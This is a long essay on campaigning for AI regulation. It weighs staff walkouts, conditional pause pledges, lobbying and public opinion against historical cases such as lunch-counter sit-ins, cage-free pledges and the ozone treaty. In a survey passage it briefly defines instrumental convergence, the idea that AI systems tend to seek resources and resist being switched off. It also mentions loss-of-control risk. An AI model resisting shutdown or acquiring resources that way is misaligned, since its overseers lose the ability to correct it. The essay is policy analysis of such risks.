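Dawson College's *changing sides doesnt always make for transformation* (2017), a repost of an article by Chenoweth, lists transport workers in the California farm workers' movement among its examples of defection. That movement was fighting employers, and the growers needed transport workers to move their crops. Anyone with similar leverage over an AI company would have to be hard to replace and open to persuasion by the movement.

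In AI policy campaigns, research staff are the closest equivalent to a regime's potential defectors. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes AI workers' early successes to a shared culture and to the shortage of people with their skills. Companies were then paying specialists with little experience between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

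Suppliers of chips and computing are even harder to replace, since a company can't train a frontier model without them. But Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in AI developers that buy their products, so cutting one off would lose them sales and devalue their investment. Other investors could withhold money, but most invested because they expected rapid progress.

Customers can leave, but losing any one of them matters little, and many of the people most worried about AI may not be paying for it. Insurers have more reason to be cautious, and in late 2025 several large American ones asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. But they were responding to possible losses rather than to protest, and an AI developer can usually keep training models without catastrophe insurance.

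Regulators could stop a company from training AI models if the law required a licence to do so. But most campaigners are trying to get such a law passed, so they can't rely on the power it would give regulators.

### What refusing costs and what conceding costs

Even a group that could hurt a company badly may not get what it wants, because the company also considers what it would lose by giving in. The political scientist Joseph Luders built a model around this comparison in a 2010 book on the American civil rights movement. *Disruption cost* is what the movement costs its target for as long as the target refuses. *Concession cost* is what the target would lose, or expects to lose, by granting the demand. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses that the model predicts:

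| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low disruption cost | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: opposes the movement consistently |
| High disruption cost | Accommodator: gives in | Vacillator: alternates between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

The model helps explain why some white businesses in the segregated South gave in while others fought. Black customers could shop in a downtown department store but not sit at its lunch counter. The store depended partly on their money, and a sit-in also drove away white shoppers who wanted to avoid trouble. Sit-ins posed little threat to farms and factories.

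Store owners resisted at first because they overestimated how much desegregation would cost them. They expected wealthier white customers to leave if black customers sat beside them, according to *Southern Business and Public Accommodations*. National chains accepted desegregation only after they had lost a lot of money to sit-ins and boycotts over long periods, and in most cases the white reaction was much milder than they had feared. In Birmingham, Alabama, the business leader Sidney Smyer helped negotiate a settlement in 1963 while remaining a segregationist. In *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, Young argues that the movement won because it directly hurt the interests of white business owners.

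Luders (2010), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, makes a similar point about white Southerners in general. Most of them preferred segregation, but relatively few gained much from it, so organised resistance to desegregation was often weak and segregation was less secure than public opinion alone suggested.

In *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, Michael Biggs and Kenneth Andrews (2015) tested the effect of the sit-ins on 334 Southern cities. Students held sit-ins in 66 of them between February and mid-April 1960, before any Southern city had desegregated its lunch counters in response. After controlling for local organisations, politics and the economy, Biggs and Andrews found that a sit-in made the odds of desegregation by the end of the year about five times as high. A city with a one-in-five chance of desegregating would have had a better than even chance after a sit-in. Sit-ins in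 nearby cities also helped, probably in part because businesses wanted to avoid sit-ins of their own.

Other results fit the model. A white segregationist organisation, which could threaten a store with its own boycott, reduced the odds of desegregation by about five-sixths. Desegregation by the end of 1961 was also more likely where black residents had more money to spend in total. Students did not choose where to protest at random, so some unmeasured difference between cities could explain part of the effect of protest. But the effect remained when Biggs and Andrews compared only cities within the same state.

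Luders means the model to cover politicians as well as businesses, but it fits some politicians poorly. Turner and De Fazio applied it to Northern Ireland, where civil rights marchers in 1968 demanded fair housing and equal votes in local elections. That November the government responded with a plan that abolished extra votes for companies but did not give every adult a vote. This was the kind of token concession a vacillator makes, and it divided the movement. But William Craig, the home affairs minister, never wavered, though he stood to lose a lot whether he conceded or resisted. He opposed the movement even after he lost his post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model needs to include ideology and emotion. These would matter for an AI executive who believes they have a duty to build the technology first.

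### A cheap concession and an expensive one

To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose 30 researchers will leave an AI company unless it meets their demand, and each departure costs the company $5 million in recruitment and delays. The disruption cost, D, is then $150 million. The researchers might ask the company to drop one military contract, or to stop training frontier models for a year while its rivals continue.

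| | Drop one contract | Halt frontier training alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption cost of refusing, D | 30 × $5 million = $150 million | 30 × $5 million = $150 million |
| Profit lost each year by conceding | $30 million | $3 billion |
| Years of lost profit | 3 | 2 |
| Concession cost, C | $90 million | $6 billion |
| C ÷ D | 0.6 | 40 |
| Predicted response | Give in | Resist |

The same threat from the same staff wins the first demand but not the second, the halt. If each departure cost the company $5 million, 1,200 people would have to leave before D matched C. Fewer would be enough if they left together, because a company that loses a whole team has no one left from it to train replacements. If a mass departure raised the cost to $15 million per person, 400 departures would be enough. Departures spread over several years would never have that effect.

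The company would also weigh factors to which the table assigns no monetary value. A contract may give it access to a much larger market. Executives who believe the next model might be catastrophic should count avoiding a catastrophe as a benefit of halting, but they may expect a rival to build the model anyway.

### How companies respond to campaigns

Companies make concessions fairly often, usually when the demand costs little to meet. Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007) examined protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990 and found that share prices fell by roughly 0.4% to 1% over a few weeks, relative to what overall market movements would have predicted. The fall was larger when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when newspapers covered it more.

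For a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.5% fall in share price is a loss of $5 billion, which seems larger than the cost of most concessions. But its shares can move that much on an ordinary day, and they might fall much further if it announced that it would stop training models. Biggs and Andrews observe that such studies show that protest can impose costs, but not that the costs are high enough to win real concessions.

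King later studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that about a quarter of the boycotts covered by the national press won some concession. They seldom reduced sales much and worked mainly by damaging the company's reputation. Companies were more likely to concede if their reputation or sales were already declining. The success rate excludes boycotts that the national press didn't cover, which probably did worse.

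Campaigns against battery cages for hens have a better record. In 2015 and 2016 animal welfare groups pressed one food company after another to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and well over a hundred American companies promised to do so, mostly by 2025. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of such groups, reported in 2023 that companies around the world had met 89% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2022. McDonald's met its American pledge about two years early.

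The 89% is a share of pledges, though, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a supermarket that sells billions of eggs. Several large American grocers missed or weakened their 2025 targets. The share of American hens that are cage-free rose from roughly 10% in 2016 to a little over 40% in 2025, but meeting every pledge would have required about two-thirds. Some of the increase came from state laws, including California's.

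Cage-free eggs cost only a few cents more each, and companies had up to ten years to switch. Each company's pledge also made the next one easier to win, because farmers built more cage-free barns and the companies that hadn't pledged began to look unusual. By contrast, when AI developers agree to pause one at a time, the last few have more reason to refuse than the first, because each developer that stops leaves more customers for those that continue.

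### What AI workers have won

The best-known success of AI workers came from a demand that Google drop one contract. In March 2018 Google's staff and the public learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Belfield recounts that 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April and that in June Google announced it would not renew the contract. The company also published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

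About a dozen Google employees had resigned over Maven. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at first, although leaked emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year. Giving it up was a small loss compared with the risk of losing scarce engineers.

The work continued, and Palantir took over much of it. Google's restraint also weakened. In December 2022 it was one of four companies that won shares of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion in total. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. That year nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, with no visible result. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it.

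In 2020, Belfield noted a warning from two anonymous employees that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A concession that depends on staff pressure lasts only as long as the pressure does. A law is harder to reverse, though governments do repeal laws, as Australia did with its carbon price.

Staff have also asked for changes in how companies treat dissent. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let people raise concerns about risk anonymously and to stop punishing those who speak up. OpenAI had just released most former employees from agreements not to criticise it, after an outcry over the terms. Neither that release nor the letter's requests required a company to slow its AI development.

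The largest threat to resign came in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed. He was back within five days. The episode shows that AI staff can force a company to reverse a decision when nearly all of them act together. But conditions were unusually favourable, because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival, and the board could grant the demand immediately. If the same people demanded a halt to training, they would be putting their income and shares at risk.

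The resignations of 2026 were individual. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work real but inadequate under the pressure to compete, and that he objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

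A departing Anthropic researcher was among the company's first employees to leave over safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his Wall Street Journal interview. A safety researcher had left earlier in the year to write poetry, warning that the world was in danger. Several people had resigned from OpenAI and other companies over similar concerns.

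In the thread announcing his departure, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to use the moment to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves that it was all going to happen anyway. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, but stayed in his job. His reply resembles what Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates call open criticism when soldiers do it. Criticism from inside an army can weaken a ruler by making other soldiers doubt that their comrades will obey. But Anthropic's executives had been warning about the same risks for years, so a colleague who agreed with them gave staff little new reason to stop.

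### Replacement, automation and rivals

Coxon accepted that his own departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year, which shows how little a resignation may change if the researcher joins a competitor. The industry loses someone's work only if that person leaves it altogether, as Coxon later did, and even then the company can hire someone else. Replacements are likely to be less worried than he was, so a series of resignations could leave a company with fewer people willing to object from inside.

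Dictators and AI companies can both replace people who refuse to cooperate, but a dictator with a crowd outside the palace has no time to train new soldiers, whereas an AI company usually has months to hire replacements. The company would be most vulnerable just before an important deadline, when a whole team's refusal could delay a model and there would be no time to hire another team.

That vulnerability is shrinking because AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. The talent shortage that Belfield identified gave staff their bargaining power, but a company that can complete a hundred-person project with ten researchers and many AI agents is hurt less if the other ninety leave. Those ten might gain bargaining power for a while, since each would direct far more work. But ten people are easier to pay well and select for loyalty than a hundred,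 and even they will lose that power if AI comes to do nearly all the research, so staff who intend to use it have a reason to do so soon.

A more basic difference from regime change is that AI companies have rivals. If one company stops, its competitors can hire its staff, win its customers and buy the computing power it no longer needs, whereas no competing dictator takes over a country's prisons when the army stops obeying. According to Coxon, many people at Anthropic understand the risks but feel they have to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Someone who believes this could think that a successful campaign against Anthropic alone would make the world more dangerous.

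### Pausing only if others do

To address this problem, some campaigners ask a company to promise that it will stop if its rivals also stop, as Michaël Trazzi did in the hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. A company doesn't lose customers by making this promise while its competitors continue, and if all of them make it, none can use the others as an excuse for continuing.

Southern businesses faced a smaller version of the problem. Biggs and Andrews describe how the managers of two national chains in Austin, Texas, refused to desegregate their lunch counters unless locally owned stores joined them, because they didn't want white customers to single them out as Northerners. In Nashville, six stores desegregated at the same time, on a trial basis and without advance publicity. Acting together lowered the concession cost for each store because angry white customers had fewer places to go.

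In the earlier example of an invented company, campaigners can win a conditional promise most easily when it is least likely to lead to a pause. Suppose a year's halt would cost the company $1 billion if every rival halted too, instead of $6 billion if it halted alone. That is still more than the $150 million its staff can threaten, but the promise takes effect only if the rivals agree. If the company thinks there is a 5% chance of that, the expected cost is $50 million and it should sign. Above 15%, the expected cost exceeds $150 million and it should refuse.

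The result changes if the company's leaders believe their own warnings. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. An executive who agreed, and who thought a joint pause would lower the risk, might value the pause at far more than $1 billion. Such a company should sign willingly and press its rivals to do the same. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated and verifiable mechanism before Coxon left, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). That call does not bind the company to stop, but campaigners can ask it to state exactly which conditions would be enough.

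Checking that everyone has stopped is much harder than it was in Nashville, where anyone could walk into a store and see who was sitting at the counter. A training run happens inside a data centre, and a company could describe it as routine work on an existing model. An agreement would also have to include Chinese developers and any newcomer with enough chips. American competition law might prevent rivals from agreeing to limit their output without the government's approval.

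Coxon thought that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of AI development. He suggested that the global race might require governments and companies to take costly steps such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Only governments could enforce such a ban, so a campaign that begins by asking companies for conditional promises eventually has to win over governments too.

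Pressure on companies may help policy campaigns. *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes*, by Banerjee, Young and Schwartz, examines how the American government distributed anti-poverty money in the South between 1965 and 1968. It argues that black movements influenced the allocations by disrupting their business opponents, and that scholars and activists put too much emphasis on targeting officials directly. The movements were influencing how the government carried out an existing programme, which is easier than getting a new law passed. An AI company that had promised to pause if others did would at least find it awkward to lobby against a law that made the others pause.

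## Expert opinion, lobbying and public attention

AI companies that want to weaken a law usually try to do this in meetings about details, such as how much computing power brings a model under the rules or who gets to test it. Few voters follow these meetings. Many people in AI policy therefore think that elites and experts decide technical regulation, and that campaigners should persuade them instead of organizing mass protests.

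The word "elites" covers groups that often disagree about AI, such as chief executives, computer science professors, senior officials and rich voters. Evidence that companies shape regulation doesn't show that scientists do, and may show that companies can ignore scientists.

### Quiet politics

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, found that organised managers largely made the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people can lose their jobs as a result, but most voters find the rules boring. Managers had more lobbying capacity than anyone else and legislators deferred to them, both of which mattered more than campaign donations.

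The book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, sums up the argument as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much public attention an issue gets. If voters will never ask about a subject, a legislator gains little by mastering it and can leave it to a committee of specialists. Many of these specialists work for the companies concerned or owe their seats to those companies. Once the news covers the subject, the legislator has to think about voters who may dislike what the committee wants.

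Business can still win when people are paying attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, discusses several Swiss referendums in which voters overrode a united business lobby on immigration and executive pay, but rejected an inheritance tax after business associations presented it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Attention seems to make public opinion matter more, which helps a campaign only if the public agrees with it.

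This theory predicts that different groups will win at different stages of the same AI law. A campaign could use a frightening incident to get a licensing act through parliament, then lose much of what it had won when a standards committee decides which models need a licence. Outright bans are harder to settle out of public view because anyone can understand them.

AI campaigners have an advantage that opponents of takeover rules lacked. The recognised experts on takeovers were largely the managers, so legislators who deferred to experts were deferring to business. On AI, some of the most cited researchers want stricter rules than most companies do, so a legislator who defers to them may oppose the industry even if few voters are paying attention.

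Governments may also protect an industry because the economy depends on it. Culpepper notes that Irish governments of different parties kept the low taxes that attracted American technology firms, even during the noisy politics of austerity. A government that relies on AI investment for growth has a similar reason to hold back from regulating AI. But companies under pressure don't always stay united. After the financial crisis, once the British government had decided to impose structural reforms on large banks, each bank began to fight for its own interests. AI developers already disagree in public about regulation, so a determined government could exploit those divisions.

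### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson gave another reason why companies often win. He classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics, such as a dispute between unions and employers | Entrepreneurial politics, such as limits on factory pollution |
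| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics, such as a subsidy for one crop | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions |

A law to restrain frontier AI would distribute costs and benefits much as pollution limits do. A handful of developers would bear most of the direct cost, while any reduction in risk would be spread over everyone. Suppose the law is worth $20 to each of 250 million adults, or $5 billion in total, and costs five companies $600 million each, or $3 billion in total. The benefits exceed the costs, but with $600 million at stake, each company has a strong incentive to hire lobbyists, while a $20 benefit gives an adult little reason to attend even one meeting.

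Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, formalise a related problem. They ask when people whom AI will harm later would join those whom it is already harming, such as illustrators who have lost work. Let c be the cost of joining, b the yearly benefit to each member if the movement wins, and r the rate at which members discount the future. If uniting raises the chance of victory from q₀ to q₁, it is worthwhile for a member when

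(q₁ − q₀) × b / (eʳ − 1) > c.

If uniting raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points and victory is worth $20 a year, joining is worth about $39 to a patient person with a discount rate of 0.05, but only about $3 to an impatient person with a rate of 0.5. If joining costs $10 in time and bus fares, only the patient person will join.

The model overstates how willing ordinary citizens are to take part, because it assumes that the larger coalition forms only if every member agrees. Any one member's refusal would therefore stop the movement from uniting. In a real country, one person's absence changes almost nothing, so even someone who cares a great deal may leave the work to others.

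Park and Tegmark also find that a movement facing a strong opponent does best when it is completely united. In the simplest version of the model, a united movement has an 80% chance of beating an AI industry that is twice as strong overall but split into ten parts. That chance falls to a third if the movement is split into five parts, and to about one in a thousand if it is split into ten. The drop is steep because the model has the parts of each side fight one at a time, which strongly favours unity.

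Wilson thought that diffuse interests can win when a skilled advocate, whom he called an entrepreneur, makes people notice a harm and embarrasses the industry. In 1966 General Motors had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee for having private detectives investigate Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had criticised the safety of its cars. Congress passed a car safety law within six months.

Wilson's scheme also predicts which AI campaigns will organise most easily. People who live next to a planned data centre would bear concentrated costs, and publishers already bear them when companies use their books for training. Both should form lasting groups more quickly than people worried about a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

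### Whose preferences predict American policy

The best-known evidence for rule by elites is a 2014 article by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each proposal, Gilens and Page estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change took place within four years. Bashir (2015) reprints their main results:

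| Whose preferences | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens (50th percentile) | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites (90th percentile) | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A higher coefficient means that a group's support is more strongly linked to a proposal's adoption. Average citizens' support was linked to adoption when Gilens and Page looked at it alone, but that link almost vanished once they accounted for the other two groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

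Critics doubt that the data can separate the two income groups, because their views are very similar. The correlation between them is 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Bashir tested the method on simulated data in which the true influence of each group was known. When average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the elites, the method's estimate was still practically zero in over 20% of trials. The full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

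In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien took the simpler approach of counting how often the rich and the middle class got their way. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) reports that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 policies, about 90% of the total. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the middle class got its way 87 times (47%), according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. The rich won the other 53%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

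Gilens responded to this kind of count in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, his reply to an earlier critique by Peter Enns. He distinguishes getting the policy one wants from causing it, since average citizens may often win only because richer people want the same thing. That is a fair point about the 1,594 agreements, but it can't explain the 87 wins over the rich. Interest groups may have been behind some of those.

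Gilens had also tried to separate the groups' influence by keeping only proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) shows that this step can itself make a group look powerless. A commenter on Gelman's blog post about the article, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), gives an example. Suppose politicians weigh rich and poor equally. One proposal has the support of 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich, and another has the reverse. Average support is 50% for both, so both have the same chance of passing. Someone comparing only these two proposals would see that support among the poor rises from 30% to 70% without changing the chance of passing, and would wrongly conclude that politicians ignore the poor.

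In the real data, proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were also more likely to pass at any given level of support, which distorted the comparison further. When Enns analysed these proposals separately from those the poor liked more, greater support from either group went with a higher chance of adoption. Enns does not conclude that the groups have equal influence. Further simulations showed that the corrected method would make politicians appear to respond to both groups even if they listened to only one.

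Treating the public as a whole avoids this problem. In Enns's analysis, public support predicted policy change at least as well as the positions of business groups. The coefficients were 3.11 for public support and 2.37 for business groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. The coefficient for mass-membership groups was 1.11.

None of these studies tests whether experts decide technical regulation. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. The data do not separately measure the influence of scientists, executives or billionaires, and Enns agreed with Gelman that the very rich probably have much more influence. The sample also includes only proposals that pollsters chose to ask about, and they rarely ask about the details that companies settle quietly.

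### What lobbying money buys

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of lobbying in Washington, covers many more of those obscure issues. The researchers asked a random sample of lobbyists, weighted towards the most active organisations, to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. Baumgartner and colleagues identified everyone who played a major part on each side and followed the issues for about four years.

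Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. When it did change, large changes were more than twice as common as small ones over the four years. One campaign to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills failed even though rich companies and consumer groups backed it and it had no organised opponents.

Resources predicted the winner poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying got its preferred outcome on 52% of issues, the side with larger campaign contributions on 47%, and the side with more members on 53%. None of these figures differs significantly from 50%. This is partly because rich organisations often face each other and often have allies with little money. When drug companies fought a proposal to allow cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa, ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists, opposed them, but so did many other citizens' groups,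 which narrowed the gap in resources.

Money mattered somewhat more when Baumgartner and colleagues compared each side with its rivals and held other factors constant. A side seeking change had a 17% chance of at least partial success within two years if it was relatively poor (at the 20th percentile) and a 32% chance if it was relatively rich (at the 80th). For a side defending existing policy, the chances of success were 76% and 94%, so a poor defender was still much more likely to win than a rich challenger.

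The president's position made the largest difference. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% if it was. This suggests that persuading officials matters, although presidents may also choose fights they expect to win.

These results don't show that wealth is harmless in politics. Existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, and lobbyists may never work on an issue that money keeps off the agenda. The sample also undercounts disputes confined to courts or regulatory agencies, which would settle much of the detail of an AI law.

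The advantage of defending existing policy helps AI companies when Congress considers new limits on them, but it helps their opponents when the companies ask Congress to override state AI laws. For example, in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop such a measure from a budget bill.

### Experts and the ozone layer

In the lobbying study, scientific evidence occasionally settled an issue. After a report showed that removing sulphur from petrol would cut harmful emissions more than redesigning engines, carmakers joined environmentalists in supporting new limits. Oil refiners had trouble arguing against the limits. The science mattered partly because it gave one powerful industry a reason to oppose another.

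The political scientist Peter Haas called a network of specialists who influence policy in this way an *epistemic community*. Its members agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence, and what governments should do. They have most influence when officials know they need someone to explain a problem to them. They may advise a government from outside or take jobs within it.

Haas's main example was the agreement to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were releasing chlorine that destroyed ozone. Maxwell (1997) notes that James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed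 to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to end it altogether.

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that an epistemic community played a primary role by gathering evidence, passing it to governments and manufacturers, and helping them write policies. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists its members by institution, including Molina and Rowland, Robert Watson of NASA, and Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. Some of the experts therefore already worked in government and did not need to win access to it.

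When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, experts agreed that the risk to the ozone layer was serious enough to act on. They were still debating what caused the severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that British researchers had reported in 1985. Decisive measurements from an expedition that flew through the ozone hole became public about two weeks after the signing.

Industry changed its position before the treaty. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how leading chemical firms first opposed international limits, then supported them, and later raced to sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed limits in 1986. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998) finds that the company's management stayed much the same through its early changes of strategy, so new managers can't explain them. The reasons were probably commercial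 as well as scientific. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the patents on them had expired in the 1940s, whereas DuPont could patent new chemicals. The company also preferred a treaty to American rules alone, because a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too.

Substitutes made the concession cheaper, but their development depended partly on the threat of regulation. DuPont cut back its research on them around 1980, when that threat faded, and expanded it again in 1986, when the threat returned. Companies had little reason to develop a more expensive chemical while the cheap one remained legal.

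The role of public pressure in the Montreal Protocol is disputed. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* describes the usual account, in which scientists become certain, the public demands action, governments respond and industry then invents substitutes. An article in Dialogue Earth argues that the evidence for each of these steps is weak and that public opinion was not an important factor. That seems right about the 1987 negotiations, which no mass movement forced on governments. But American consumers had turned away from CFC sprays in the mid-1970s, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. This early pressure ended the use of CFCs that was easiest to give up and left American producers wanting their foreign rivals to face limits too.

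Like CFCs, AI has a small number of leading producers. But an AI developer that stopped training frontier models would give up its main business, not 2% of its sales, and it has no obvious substitute to sell. Systems built for one purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, could replace some uses of general models, but not the product that investors are paying for.

### What AI researchers and voters think

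AI researchers agree that the risk from AI deserves attention but disagree about how large it is. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and the answers predate most of the recent progress in AI.

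Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist being switched off.

The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, is the closest thing AI has to the ozone assessments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and its 96 contributors included experts nominated by 30 countries. The report says experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some find it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that matters because the harm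 would be so great. The report makes no policy recommendations. A second edition followed in February 2026.

In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did more than 100,000 other people, including the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The list of signatories shows unusually wide political support, but not what most AI researchers think, because it includes only people who agreed.

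The public is more united than the researchers. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. A poll for the Future of Life Institute the same year found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

Far fewer people treated it as a priority. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, about 1% or fewer mentioned advancing technology. The incidents and resignations of 2026 have probably raised that figure, but far more people named prices, immigration and the quality of government in 2025. In Culpepper's terms, an issue with 80% support is still quiet if only 1% of people consider it the most important problem. Politicians can therefore agree with the majority in an interview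 and vote the other way at little risk.

### Election money

AI companies and investors have prepared for AI to become a more prominent political issue. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. By February 2026 Meta had committed about $65 million to its own committees, mainly for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums date from before most of the 2026 primaries, so the final totals are probably higher.

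The finding that the bigger spender wins only about half the time may not apply here. Baumgartner and colleagues collected their data before 2010, when court rulings allowed committees of this kind to raise and spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates. A large fund can also work without being spent, if legislators drop a bill to avoid becoming its next target, and there would then be no losing side to count.

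Election spending can also keep an issue out of public debate. In 2024 Fairshake, a committee funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary on advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency. Other politicians learned that opposing the industry was dangerous, without voters hearing about its regulation. If committees funded by the AI industry do the same, campaigners could tell voters who paid for the advertisements and why.

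### Whether to persuade officials or voters first

People who favour starting with experts and officials can point to how much insiders achieved on ozone, and to how much White House support mattered in Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying study. Both came without large marches. By December 2025 the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British MPs and peers to back binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, largely by briefing them in person, while no street protest about AI in Britain had drawn more than a few hundred people. Lobbyists told Baumgartner and colleagues that their reputation was their most valuable asset and took years to build. A campaign that blocks office doors might lose its access to politicians, and perhaps that of more moderate groups too.

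People who have that worry sometimes assume that disruptive activists don't understand policy. In *Protests and Policies*, Corry and Reiner (2021) surveyed people at five European climate camps and compared them with Green Party members at party conferences. The camps' members used direct action against power stations and airports. They knew about as much about policy as the party members, or more, and interest in policy went together with support for radical change. They had chosen to attend a workshop on carbon capture, so they were probably better informed than other activists. Still, the same people may be able to protest and to discuss a draft law, even if officials would rather not meet them.

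People who would start with voters reply that experts have already warned about AI. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Within six months, Britain had held an international summit and set up an institute to test models, and President Joe Biden had ordered developers to report safety results to the government. None of these measures stopped anyone from training a model, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Climate scientists have agreed far more strongly than AI researchers for decades, yet global emissions rose for most of that time.

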